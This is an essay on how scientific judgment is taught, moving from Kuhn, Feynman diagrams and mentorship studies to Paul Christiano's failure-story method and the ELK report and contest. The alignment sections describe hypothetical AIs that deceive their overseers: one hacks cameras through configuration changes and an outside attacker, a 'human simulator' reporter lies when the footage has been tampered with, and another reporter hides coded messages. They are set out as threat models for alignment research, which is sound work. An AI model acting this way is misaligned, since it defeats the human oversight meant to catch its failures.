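Thomas Kuhn had a more specific account of how scientists learn to think alike. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he used the word "exemplars" for the solved problems that students meet in textbooks, laboratories and examinations. He began with the common complaint of students who read a chapter, feel that they understand it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn thought that a student who skipped such problems would hardly know the theory at all, whereas most people assumed that the problems only give practice in applying a theory the student already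 knows.

His example was Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*. For a falling body, physicists write it as *mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*². For a simple pendulum it becomes *mg* sin *θ* = −*ml* d²*θ*/d*t*², and for a gyroscope it is so different that a beginner may not recognise it. Students have no rule for getting from the general law to the version they need. They learn to see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved, and then write the equation by analogy.

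Kuhn thought that researchers make discoveries in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he learned to see the ball's motion as similar to the swing of a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens wanted to know how a real pendulum, whose weight is spread out, swings. He imagined it as many point pendulums joined together and asked what would happen if they separated in mid-swing. Each would rise to a different height, but their common centre of gravity would rise exactly as far as it had fallen.

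Daniel Bernoulli then used the same idea to find how fast water leaves a hole in a tank. When a little water escapes through a hole at depth *h*, the tank changes as if that water had fallen the distance *h* from the surface to the hole. Water thrown straight up at speed *v* rises *v*²/2*g*. If the rise must equal the fall, then *v* = √(2*gh*). Bernoulli's contemporaries could have recited Huygens's principle without seeing that a leaking tank resembles a pendulum.

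Kuhn borrowed Polanyi's phrase "tacit knowledge" for what students learn this way. Critics complained that he had made science a matter of private intuition. He replied that the members of a successful group share these ways of seeing and have tested them. But his evidence was historical, and he did not measure what students learned with and without exemplars.

Students can learn from exemplars without a teacher, since textbooks are full of them. An essay on tacit knowledge on the blog Nintil suggests that a large library of examples, each with its context, could speed up the training of experts in many fields, though it presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Such a library would be hard to fill in conceptual alignment, because exemplars teach reliably only when their solutions are right.

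### How Feynman diagrams spread

The best-documented case of a theoretical skill passing between people is the spread of Feynman diagrams. The historian David Kaiser traced it through journals, letters and dissertations in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005). In the 1940s physicists were struggling with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and a full calculation has to include every possible exchange. Each extra photon shrinks a contribution by a factor of about 137, so in principle physicists could add up the simplest cases and ignore the rest. But even the first round of corrections ran to hundreds of algebraic terms, and the calculations kept giving infinity.

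Richard Feynman's diagrams helped physicists keep track of the terms in their calculations. A physicist draws one diagram for each distinct way the particles can interact, with a line for each particle and a junction wherever an electron emits or absorbs a photon. Each line and junction stands for a mathematical factor. For example, two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, so the physicist draws nine diagrams, then evaluates and adds the nine corresponding expressions.

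Feynman presented the method to 27 other theorists in the spring of 1948, at the end of a long day, and hardly anyone followed him. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked what rules governed the diagrams. Even experts struggled with the method. Hans Bethe, a leading authority on the theory and Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, repeatedly asked for coaching, and Robert Marshak of Rochester had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. In the winter of 1950, three young physicists exchanged increasingly detailed letters to find out why each got a different answer to what was supposed to be the same problem.

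Freeman Dyson, a young English physicist, supplied the missing rules. He had talked at length with Feynman, at Cornell and on a drive across the country, and then with Julian Schwinger, whose rival method used no diagrams. Dyson proved the methods equivalent and published step-by-step instructions for drawing the diagrams and translating them into mathematics, months before Feynman's own articles came out. That autumn he joined 11 other junior theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Their new building wasn't ready, so they shared one office for much of the term, and Dyson taught the others there.

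These physicists soon took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Kaiser found 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had trained, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80 per cent were still students or postdoctoral researchers when they began, and most older physicists did not learn the method.

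Departments without a member of this network did not use the diagrams, even years after the instructions were in print. One of Dyson's first pupils advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or leave, because nobody in town could teach him. Soviet physicists began adopting the diagrams about as quickly as physicists elsewhere only after they resumed meeting Americans in person in the mid-1950s.

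In one respect this is stronger evidence than the laser study. The early laser articles left out details on purpose, whereas Dyson tried to explain everything, and personal teaching still mattered. Kaiser establishes that clear published instructions produced very few users on their own, but not that people were unable to learn from print. Some physicists outside the network may never have tried, because nobody around them was working on problems that needed the diagrams. The physicists at Princeton were also a selected group.

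The physicists passed on more than Dyson's rules. Students at Cornell came to draw diagrams that resembled each other's and differed from those drawn at Columbia, Rochester or Chicago. Norman Kroll's students at Columbia followed Dyson's derivation. It seemed less important at Rochester, and Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley almost entirely rejected it.

More than half of the articles in Kaiser's count applied the diagrams to nuclear particles, where the original justification failed. The forces between these particles are so strong that each extra exchange multiplies a diagram's contribution by between 7 and 57, instead of by 1/137. The complicated diagrams therefore outweigh the simple ones, and a physicist who calculates only the simple ones leaves out most of the answer. In late 1951, Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation of this sort. Some theorists used the diagrams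 sensibly in other ways, such as to keep track of which particles took part in which reactions. But no one could reliably calculate the strong force from them until a discovery in 1973 made it possible. For two decades, teachers had successfully taught students how to draw the diagrams, but the judgment about when to believe a calculation spread much less well.

Even a result that matched experiment could be wrong. Kroll and Robert Karplus, two of the Princeton group, used the diagrams to calculate the electron's magnetic moment as 1.001147, which agreed excellently with the latest measurements. Theorists can check each other's algebra, though, and eight years later other physicists found a series of errors that changed the fifth decimal place.

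### What theorists learn in conversation

Mathematicians report a similar gap between what they publish and what they tell each other. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, wrote that an expert can often explain a new idea to another expert in the same subfield in minutes. The same idea takes an hour as a lecture, and as a paper it may take readers hours or days. In person, people draw pictures, gesture and watch for confusion. When they write a paper, they translate their thoughts into formal language, and the reader has to translate them back.

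To show how much the translation can lose, Thurston listed ways of thinking about a derivative: the slope of a tangent, the speed of something at an instant, the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, and what the curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope. These may be logically equivalent, but a mathematician who knows only one of them will miss problems that another would make easy.

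As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston did not really understand what counted as a proof. He learned this by going to seminars, reading and talking to other students, who showed him which results people in the field took as known and which steps needed an argument. He also thought mathematicians were rather poor at checking formal correctness line by line but good at sensing where a proof might be weak. This sense is close to the ability to recognise a valid objection, and Thurston thought people acquired it from a community.

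In the 1970s Thurston quickly proved a string of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to stay away because Thurston was finishing it off. He blamed this partly on his papers, which assumed a background that few readers shared. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, students and informal notes, and that field grew. The comparison is limited because the two fields differed in other ways and Thurston was judging his own conduct. But he published correct proofs in both, so correct proofs alone evidently did not give other people his way of thinking.

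The sociologists Martina Merz and Karin Knorr Cetina studied theoretical physicists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for *Deconstruction in a "Thinking" Science* (1997). The physicists treated a hard equation somewhat as an experimenter treats equipment that won't work. They tried special cases, replaced the problem with a simpler one, varied it, and turned to colleagues when they got stuck. Published papers leave out much of this and present the route that worked. The study did not test how newcomers learn, but it suggests an answer to Collins's old difficulty of observing theorists, since they do a good deal of their thinking on blackboards and in conversation, where others can follow it.

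Theorists may also pass on judgment through casual remarks to students. In *Apprentice to Genius*, a book about several generations of American biomedical researchers, Robert Kanigel asked how a young scientist learns which problems are important. In a passage that Nintil quotes, he credited "mumbled asides and grumbled curses" over years of working together. A student who hears a teacher groan at an idea learns an opinion that no journal would print, but usually not the reasons for it.

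### Judgment when full tests are scarce

Thurston's colleagues could eventually tell whether a proof worked. Nuclear weapons designers often had to commit to a judgment with much less feedback, because full tests were expensive and governments increasingly restricted them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to ask what would happen to this expertise if the work stopped.

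The designers used computer simulations, but they said these were approximations and somebody had to judge how far to trust them. The designers also had to decide when a modified design was similar enough to a tested one. In Kuhn's terms, they needed a sense of which cases were alike. New designers acquired this sense by working with experienced ones for years and by comparing their own predictions with the results of the tests that did take place.

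MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. People could develop them again, but they would partly have to reinvent them. Nintil mentions an American experiment in which physicists with no knowledge of weapons design apparently produced a design on paper. They did not have to build it, but the result suggests that able people can replace some lost judgment by working things out again.

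The designers also had a reason to stress the importance of their judgment. The United States stopped full tests in 1992, and the belief that expertise would decay without practice helped the laboratories argue for money and further testing. The account of how the designers learned relies largely on their own testimony, although the historical evidence is independent of it.

Alignment researchers who assess a future system from simulations and weaker models are in a somewhat similar position to American weapons designers, but the designers had the results of more than a thousand past tests. A senior designer's reputation also rested partly on predictions that had come true. Nobody judging plans for aligning a superintelligence has such a record.

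### The students of eminent scientists

Researchers have used prizes and citations to study how often learning from a particular teacher makes a difference, which case studies can't show. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States. She found that 48 of them had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. In interviews, the laureates put less weight on the facts they had learned from these teachers than on standards of work and ways of thinking, including a sense of what makes a problem important.

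The figure of 48 out of 92 is less surprising because laureates chose their teachers carefully. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, a later study of laureates' academic family trees, cites Zuckerman's finding that most were quite selective about their mentor and that the two generally worked together before either had won. The biochemist Hans Krebs, for example, trained in the late 1920s with Otto Warburg, who won the prize in 1931. Krebs won in 1953 and gave Warburg much of the credit. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an essay on the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, reports that the network study found significantly more laureates among laureates' academic ancestors and descendants.

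Levi-Montalcini's case shows why academic family trees cannot establish whether teachers pass on judgment to their students. She, Salvador Luria and Renato Dulbecco all studied in Turin under the anatomist Giuseppe Levi, and all three later won Nobel Prizes, although Levi never did. Levi may have been an extraordinary teacher, or unusually gifted students may have come to him.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to separate these explanations. They assembled records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. They could not assign students to mentors at random, so they looked for mentors whose records had been indistinguishable.

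They put mentors into groups of six, matched on 11 characteristics such as discipline, gender, university rank, publications, citations and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a major scientific prize. Before the prize, the six had similar records, so they should have attracted similar students. But the future winner presumably already had the ability that later earned them the prize. If that ability can be taught, the winner's earlier students should do better than the students of the other five.

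The table shows that they did. A "superstar" is someone who won a prize, joined the US National Academy of Sciences and ranked in the top quarter of their field by citations. The adjusted figures come from regressions that control for other influences, such as the protégé's citations and number of coauthors. They are odds ratios, which are close to ratios of probabilities when outcomes are rare. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

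| Outcome for students of future prizewinners | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the National Academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Became a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The rise of two to four times reported in the paper's abstract matches neither column. The adjusted figures are the better guide, but only the one for prizes is clearly distinguishable from no effect. They may be too low, because a good mentor could help a student write papers that people cite, and a regression that holds citations constant removes that part of the benefit.

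### Separating teaching from selection and connections

Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students had started out equal. About 5 per cent of each group went first to universities in the top rank, and about 65 per cent to universities in the second rank. A sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference either. For about the first ten years, the students of future prizewinners did worse, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the other students, before overtaking them.

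Brian Uzzi suggested an explanation in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020). Solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, he said, while other scientists need time to see the value of bolder ideas. If he is right, measuring the students' success after five years would have made the future prizewinners look like the worse teachers.

These checks don't rule out selection. The design assumes that students could not see the mentors' special ability because it did not yet show in the mentors' records. But a student who talks to two professors with equal citation counts may well notice that one has better ideas. Zuckerman's laureates apparently did something like this, since they chose their mentors carefully, usually before the mentors had won the prize. The students best able to spot a future prizewinner would be those who already had good research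 judgment, which neither an IQ score nor a first job measures very well.

Connections are also hard to rule out as an explanation. Prizes depend on nominations, and a famous mentor can nominate former students or mention them to people who do. Ma and colleagues repeated the raw comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize and found much the same ratios. This answers the worry that students had chosen a mentor who was about to become famous, but connections could still explain the result, because these students could win their own prizes after the mentor had become influential.

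Connections may matter for election to the National Academy. In the regression, having a mentor who belonged to the Academy roughly doubled a protégé's odds of election, a larger effect than having a mentor who went on to win a prize. Academy members may be better teachers, but they can also help their protégés by nominating and voting for them. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes related research which found that the number of scientific prizes had grown while a small elite won more of them.

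Ma and colleagues believe that the prizewinners passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose and frame a problem. They point out that protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Students who succeeded merely by inheriting a fashionable topic would show the opposite pattern. The finding about shared papers is weaker than it looks, because success by itself lowers the share. Someone who leaves research after a doctorate may have written every paper with the mentor, while someone who flourishes for 40 years will have written most of them with other people. Ma and colleagues didn't measure tacit knowledge directly, and they recommend that future research do so.

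Selection remains a problem even in larger samples. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 researchers, mainly in biomedicine, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to later success than doctoral supervisors. Trainees also did better when their two mentors had different expertise and the trainees combined it in their own work. People may learn most once they know enough to appreciate a good mentor, but selection is also probably stronger at the postdoctoral stage, because mentors can read applicants' papers before accepting them.

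More recently, *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* analyzed 245,506 mentorships that ended between 2000 and 2013, across 22 disciplines. The link between mentors' and students' citation impact strengthened over time, and it was stronger in disciplines where impact was more unequally distributed. Inherited advantage fits this pattern more easily than good teaching does. Good teaching could also produce a link between generations, but it is less clear why it would work best in the most unequal fields.

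The most convincing evidence separating the effect of teaching from that of selection comes from Nazi Germany, where the government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors in 1933. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some other German departments lost none. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared doctoral students in mathematics at departments that lost professors with students elsewhere, before and after the dismissals. The students had not chosen to lose their professors, so their own ability was much less likely to explain the difference.

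Waldinger estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10. These are large effects in a subject done with pen and paper. But they apply to whole departments, and students whose professors had gone into exile lost recommendations and contacts as well as teaching. The effect on dissertations is probably the better evidence of teaching, because an editor can judge a proof on its merits, whereas a university appointing a professor in the 1930s also considered recommendations from those who remained.

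## Writing down how to find valid objections

Collins thought that much of the laser builders' knowledge could have gone into a manual once somebody noticed that it needed stating. Paul Christiano has likewise tried to write down one part of research judgment, the ability to see what is wrong with an idea. In *My research methodology* (2021), he explains how he searches for ways to align AI and works through three examples from his own research.

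Christiano wants to prevent egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method would lead to this depends on unknown facts, such as what future neural networks will learn, so he looks for a method that would work in the worst plausible case. He rejects a method as soon as he can tell a failure story about it, a plausible account of how it could lead to disaster. He also rejects methods that cost much more than building an equally capable AI without regard to alignment, because developers would be tempted not to use them.

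This is a high bar, but Christiano thinks it may make research easier. Researchers can usually imagine one way a method could fail more easily than everything it would do in practice, and they can reason about simple, extreme cases instead of messy real ones. In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance that researchers could find a method with no plausible failure story. He based this partly on his feeling that egregious misalignment is a strange and avoidable failure, which Yudkowsky disputes.

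### The steps

Christiano keeps several methods and failure stories in mind at once and moves between them. Set out in order, his procedure is roughly this:

1. Propose a training method that might produce an aligned AI.
2. Tell a story about how it could fail. If none comes to mind, describe the method in more detail, which makes flaws easier to find. If a precise method still has no failure story, build it and see how it works.
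3. Add detail to the failure story, and check whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world. If it does, try to repair it.
4. If the story holds, change the method or invent another that avoids the failure.
5. If no new method comes to mind, go back over the stories in more depth. It may help to state an assumption about the world that would rule some of them out.
6. If every method still fails, combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

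Christiano would count the last step as a kind of success, because it would show what makes the problem hard. One commenter pointed out that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch had described something similar. To find out whether a task was impossible, she and her colleagues tried either to prove that it was or to find an algorithm for it, switching whenever they got stuck.

### A failure story that needed repair

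Christiano's chain of examples starts with human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video they would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it can find a plan that takes over the cameras and feeds them a convincing fiction. It might change some configuration files to open a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The fiction can look better than any real future, so the AI picks that plan. Christiano thought this failure was likely eventually but far from certain. He still rejected the method, because he saw nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew.

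An obvious improvement is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. Iterated amplification, which Christiano had worked on for years, is one version of this. But the AI being evaluated may know about things that happen off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. If it learned this through a search too large to divide among the assistants, the assistants can't tell the raters whether a plan is safe.

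Christiano then considered imitative generalisation, in which developers search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the videos themselves, instead of letting the AI learn any model that predicts them. The hope is that people who understood the model could also tell whether somebody had hacked a camera. In simplified form, developers look for the model *Z* that maximises *P*(*Z*) × *P*(*D* | *Z*), where *P*(*Z*) is how plausible people find the model before seeing the videos *D*, and *P*(*D* | *Z*) is how well it lets them predict those videos.

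Suppose the best model describes the world atom by atom, and the video is easy to compute from the simulated atoms. People can then predict the video without knowing which atoms make up a camera or a person. Adding a fact *h* that connects the atoms to such things does not improve the predictions, so *P*(*D* | *Z*, *h*) = *P*(*D* | *Z*). Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so *P*(*Z*, *h*) ≤ *P*(*Z*). A model that includes *h* therefore never scores higher than the same model without it, and people may end up with excellent predictions but no way to tell whether the video is real.

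When Christiano looked more closely, he found that this story was impossible. The computer running the AI is part of the world the AI has to predict, and no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself.

The relief was temporary. The AI would have to describe at least some of the world in rougher terms than atoms, but those terms could still be finer than the concepts people use, or simple but alien. People could again predict the video from such a model without learning anything about the things they cared about. Christiano decided that the repaired story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

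Christiano saw that the atoms were incidental and that the problem came from the gap between the AI's concepts and human ones. A less experienced researcher might have stopped at the contradiction and kept a flawed method. The steps include repairing a broken story, but they don't cover how to recognise which part of it was worth keeping.

### What counts as plausible

Christiano treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. He accepts some very odd ones, because he thinks it is extremely difficult to tell completely concrete and realistic stories about future AI. A commenter asked what "plausible" meant. Accepting any story that is logically and physically possible, the commenter pointed out, would turn the method into a kind of general paranoia, while accepting only likely stories would mean it was no longer a search for the worst case. Christiano replied that nobody needs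 to draw a firm line, because the most plausible remaining failure can become less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously absurd. That seems reasonable, but two people could follow this advice faithfully and stop in different places.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked when a failure story is good enough to make someone abandon a method. He recalled that in about 2016 people had objected that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the people supervising it knew only one. He thought Christiano's later story about off-camera knowledge was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection, and asked what had changed.

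Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had to work through a great many examples to understand what a safe AI would have to do. He wrote that some of the problems should have been obvious in advance, but so many things might be broken that he couldn't give each the attention it deserved.

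Under the written rule, one plausible story would have been enough to rule out amplification in 2016. But Christiano kept working on the method, despite its known problems, until he understood which of them he could not easily fix. This may well have been sensible, since a rule that rejected every flawed idea immediately would leave nothing to improve. He also said there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. But a newcomer with only the rule could not learn from it how long to keep working on a flawed method.

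Christiano compares his failure stories with the hard cases that computer scientists use to test algorithms. A theorist might ask what happens on a network of two dense clusters with only two links between them. The theorist rarely writes out the whole network but could if challenged, whereas nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano concedes that being able to write out the full example gives theorists better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case. He thinks people in both fields learn to tell vague stories well by repeatedly making them precise, which is similar to Kuhn's account of how physics students learn from exercises.

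Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, made the same point more bluntly in a later review of the essay, calling the standards for a "plausible failure story", a "sufficiently precise algorithm" and a "sufficiently doomed" one judgment calls. He wasn't sure he would have started with AI assistants, since aligning them may be the same problem again. Yet when he first read the essay, he felt able to think productively about Christiano's problems on his own. The written procedure evidently gave him a way to begin, but that feeling is weak evidence that he would find the right objections.

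### Teaching the method as a game

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, then just Christiano and Mark Xu, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report on the gap between an AI's concepts and human ones. In *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the Center recommended the report as the clearest way to understand how it did research. The report teaches the method through a long series of worked examples.

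The central example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. If those actions would replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the predictor must in some sense know this, or it could not predict the footage correctly. The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to answer truthfully when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

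Christiano and colleagues present their method as a game called builder/breaker, which alternates between proposing an alignment method and finding a failure story for it. The opening round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which people know what happened, and hopes that it will also be honest in hard ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but their networks are different.
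3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This "direct translator" converts what the predictor knows into human concepts.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible. If this fails, the builder needs a new method.

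The breaker wins here because both reporters give the same answers in every easy case, so the training data gives the honest one no advantage. If people mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes. Their answers differ only when the AI tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

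The report defines what a breaker must show more exactly than Christiano's essay does. The breaker must show that the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The breaker may leave out details but should be able to supply them on request, as a mathematician can with an informal proof. These rules exclude many borderline cases, though the players still have to judge whether a missing detail would matter.

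Even careful authors overlooked things that readers needed to know, which Collins called mismatched salience. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an example in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). He read a draft and asked why some very basic steps would not solve the problem. The authors knew why, but had assumed that readers would work it out. When they wrote that tampering would fool a person watching the video, they meant that it would fool even someone who had the best available AI help and could see what actions the AI had taken. They added an explanation after his single question.

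### The contest

In January 2022 the Center opened the game to the public. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample the Center had described so far, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising new proposal. A method could qualify without solving the problem, as long as the breaker would need to add something new to the test case to defeat it. The Center said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand its methodology, and it encouraged them to ask "dumb questions".

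The rules also included general advice about finding objections. If a builder proposes rewarding an AI for a good score, the breaker should imagine an AI that chooses its answers purely to get that score. The builder then has to explain why training would not produce such an AI, or why the method would still work if it did.

By mid-February the Center had received 197 proposals. As it reported in *ELK prize results* (2022), it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About 16 per cent of the proposals therefore won a prize. The results grouped about 90 per cent of the submissions into families, with a counterexample for each. Some of the main ones were:

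| How the entrants hoped to get an honest reporter | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state like a random number, to choose among the situations a person would consider possible |
| Penalise a reporter if another AI could use it to predict what people believe | Training produces a human simulator so scrambled that no other AI can make use of it |
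| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides a coded message in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A tiny change in the predictor's state, like adding "not" to a sentence, may reverse the facts, so an honest reporter must also change suddenly |
| Penalise the use of many parts of the predictor | Working out what people would believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
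| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may adopt a new way of predicting, for which simulating people is easier than translating honestly |

Proposals in the first two families could earn only honourable mentions, because counterexamples already on the Center's list defeated them.

Most of these counterexamples use the same trick. The breaker supposes that simulating a person is much easier than translating honestly, then alters the human simulator slightly so that it also passes the builder's new test. The altered simulator is still easier to learn than an honest translator. A reader who had learned this trick could have broken a large share of the entries. That counts in favour of teaching by examples, but it also means the contest exercised a fairly narrow skill.

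The number and quality of the submissions surprised the Center, and several of the perspectives, tricks and counterexamples were new to it. It had also underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and most of them explored approaches it had already considered. The results list sixteen individuals and teams under the idea of making the reporter useful to another AI.

The judges acknowledged that they had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. For instance, they rejected the idea of compressing the predictor's state because the compression might itself involve simulating a person, but said it was unclear whether a computer could feasibly do this.

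### What the entrants had learned from the text

The contest comes closest to testing whether people can learn this kind of judgment from a document. The report quickly led many people to try its method, which Dyson's published instructions for Feynman diagrams did not. Some needed little time. Shah said in the comments on Karnofsky's post that he had spent perhaps five hours getting to know the report and then one hour producing a proposal and a counterexample to it.

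But Shah was already an experienced alignment researcher, as were several of the prizewinners, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education and spent 20 to 30 hours on his entries. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), they would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the Center's board. But he had spent a great deal of time talking about AI safety, including with Christiano, so his success may not be due to the written method alone.

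Xu expected the time people needed to depend heavily on their background. He thought a newcomer with a degree in mathematics or computer science might be a good fit for alignment research if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours, divided equally between reading, clearing up confusions and trying to think of ideas. For someone who had already thought a lot about alignment, his standard was two to eight hours, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than one. He made these guesses before the results were in, but they suggest that the Center did not expect the report to replace earlier training. Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people the Center might hire. It was therefore designed to select able researchers, so it can't show how much the report taught them.

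Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had never done technical safety research, is a better example of a newcomer. He took a week off work and found a proposal that dealt with the counterexamples to one group of methods in the report, though a very similar counterexample defeated it. He had given himself about a one-in-three chance of getting that far. He felt that most of his learning happened in the first three days. Another commenter, an engineer with about seven years' experience in machine learning, came up with two strategies in two hours but no counterexamples to either. The strategies seemed so easy that the engineer wondered what they had misunderstood about the problem.

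Others had trouble applying objections that were already in print. One entrant sent the Center two rough ideas and learned that the existing counterexamples were broadly meant to cover them. The entrant posted both ideas in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked why they didn't qualify. Kuhn's physics students had the same difficulty. They knew Newton's law but could not see how it applied to a pendulum. Even people who have read the argument against an old idea may need someone to tell them that their new idea is a version of it.

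Some participants also learned from each other. In Berkeley, people discussed their proposals over meals and at weekend retreats. David Dalrymple won $5,000 for an idea he had posted before the contest. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without reading an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize, and believed the Center had done so. Some of the convergence that surprised the judges may have come from such conversations, and some from everyone having studied the same examples.

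The contest mainly tested whether entrants could build a method that avoided known objections. The Center welcomed new counterexamples and paid for some, but it supplied most of the counterexamples in the results itself. The winners showed that they could apply objections someone else had found, but far fewer had to find one nobody had listed. Finding new objections is the harder part of Christiano's method to write down.

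### The same few bad ideas

The Center's experience fits a claim the alignment researcher John Wentworth made later that year in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He was answering people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research, hoping a few would succeed. That strategy works best if newcomers try different things, and Wentworth thought most of them didn't.

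Wentworth guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Those who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Newcomers with a taste for theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. Wentworth started with a variant of this himself. He had the impression, from what he called very limited data, that most people take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful.

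Wentworth thought people could get there much faster by looking for problems with their own plans, and he recommended builder/breaker as one way to do this. He added that it helps to have a second or third idea in reserve, because people give up a plan more easily when they have another to move on to. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also advises newcomers to break many proposals.

Several readers doubted that the ideas were bad. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, said that training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, and that newcomers' mistake was to present an entire research topic as a solution. Later work supports his view. By 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner were using AI agents to invent methods that reduced deception and other failures in current models. This does not show that AI can align a superintelligence, but a mentor who talked every newcomer out of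 the idea in 2022 would have turned them away from what became a productive line of work.

The commenter moridinamael worried that researchers were rejecting ideas that weren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only ideas that were guaranteed to fail. Since perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, the field could end up with many half-developed ideas that people abandoned at the first possible problem. Wentworth replied that critics who describe one unlikely failure often mean it as an example of a broad class of failures. In an unfamiliar field something unexpected will happen, so a plan that can't survive surprises will fail. Newcomers tend to argue that the particular failure is improbable and overlook the others like it.

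This is a good account of how to read an objection, but critics can exaggerate how broad the class is. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher more optimistic than Wentworth, thought the field dismissed useful ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making a person smile. He agreed that this was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it had to. He thought it very difficult to reason correctly about such things without experiments.

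Wentworth answered that nobody in a pre-paradigmatic field can prove that an approach will work or that it will fail. He concluded that most researchers should drop ideas that look unlikely to succeed, while one or two people pursue each of them in case the majority is wrong. This is a sensible way to divide a limited number of researchers if their estimates are roughly right. But Pope was questioning those estimates, and dividing up the work doesn't correct them.

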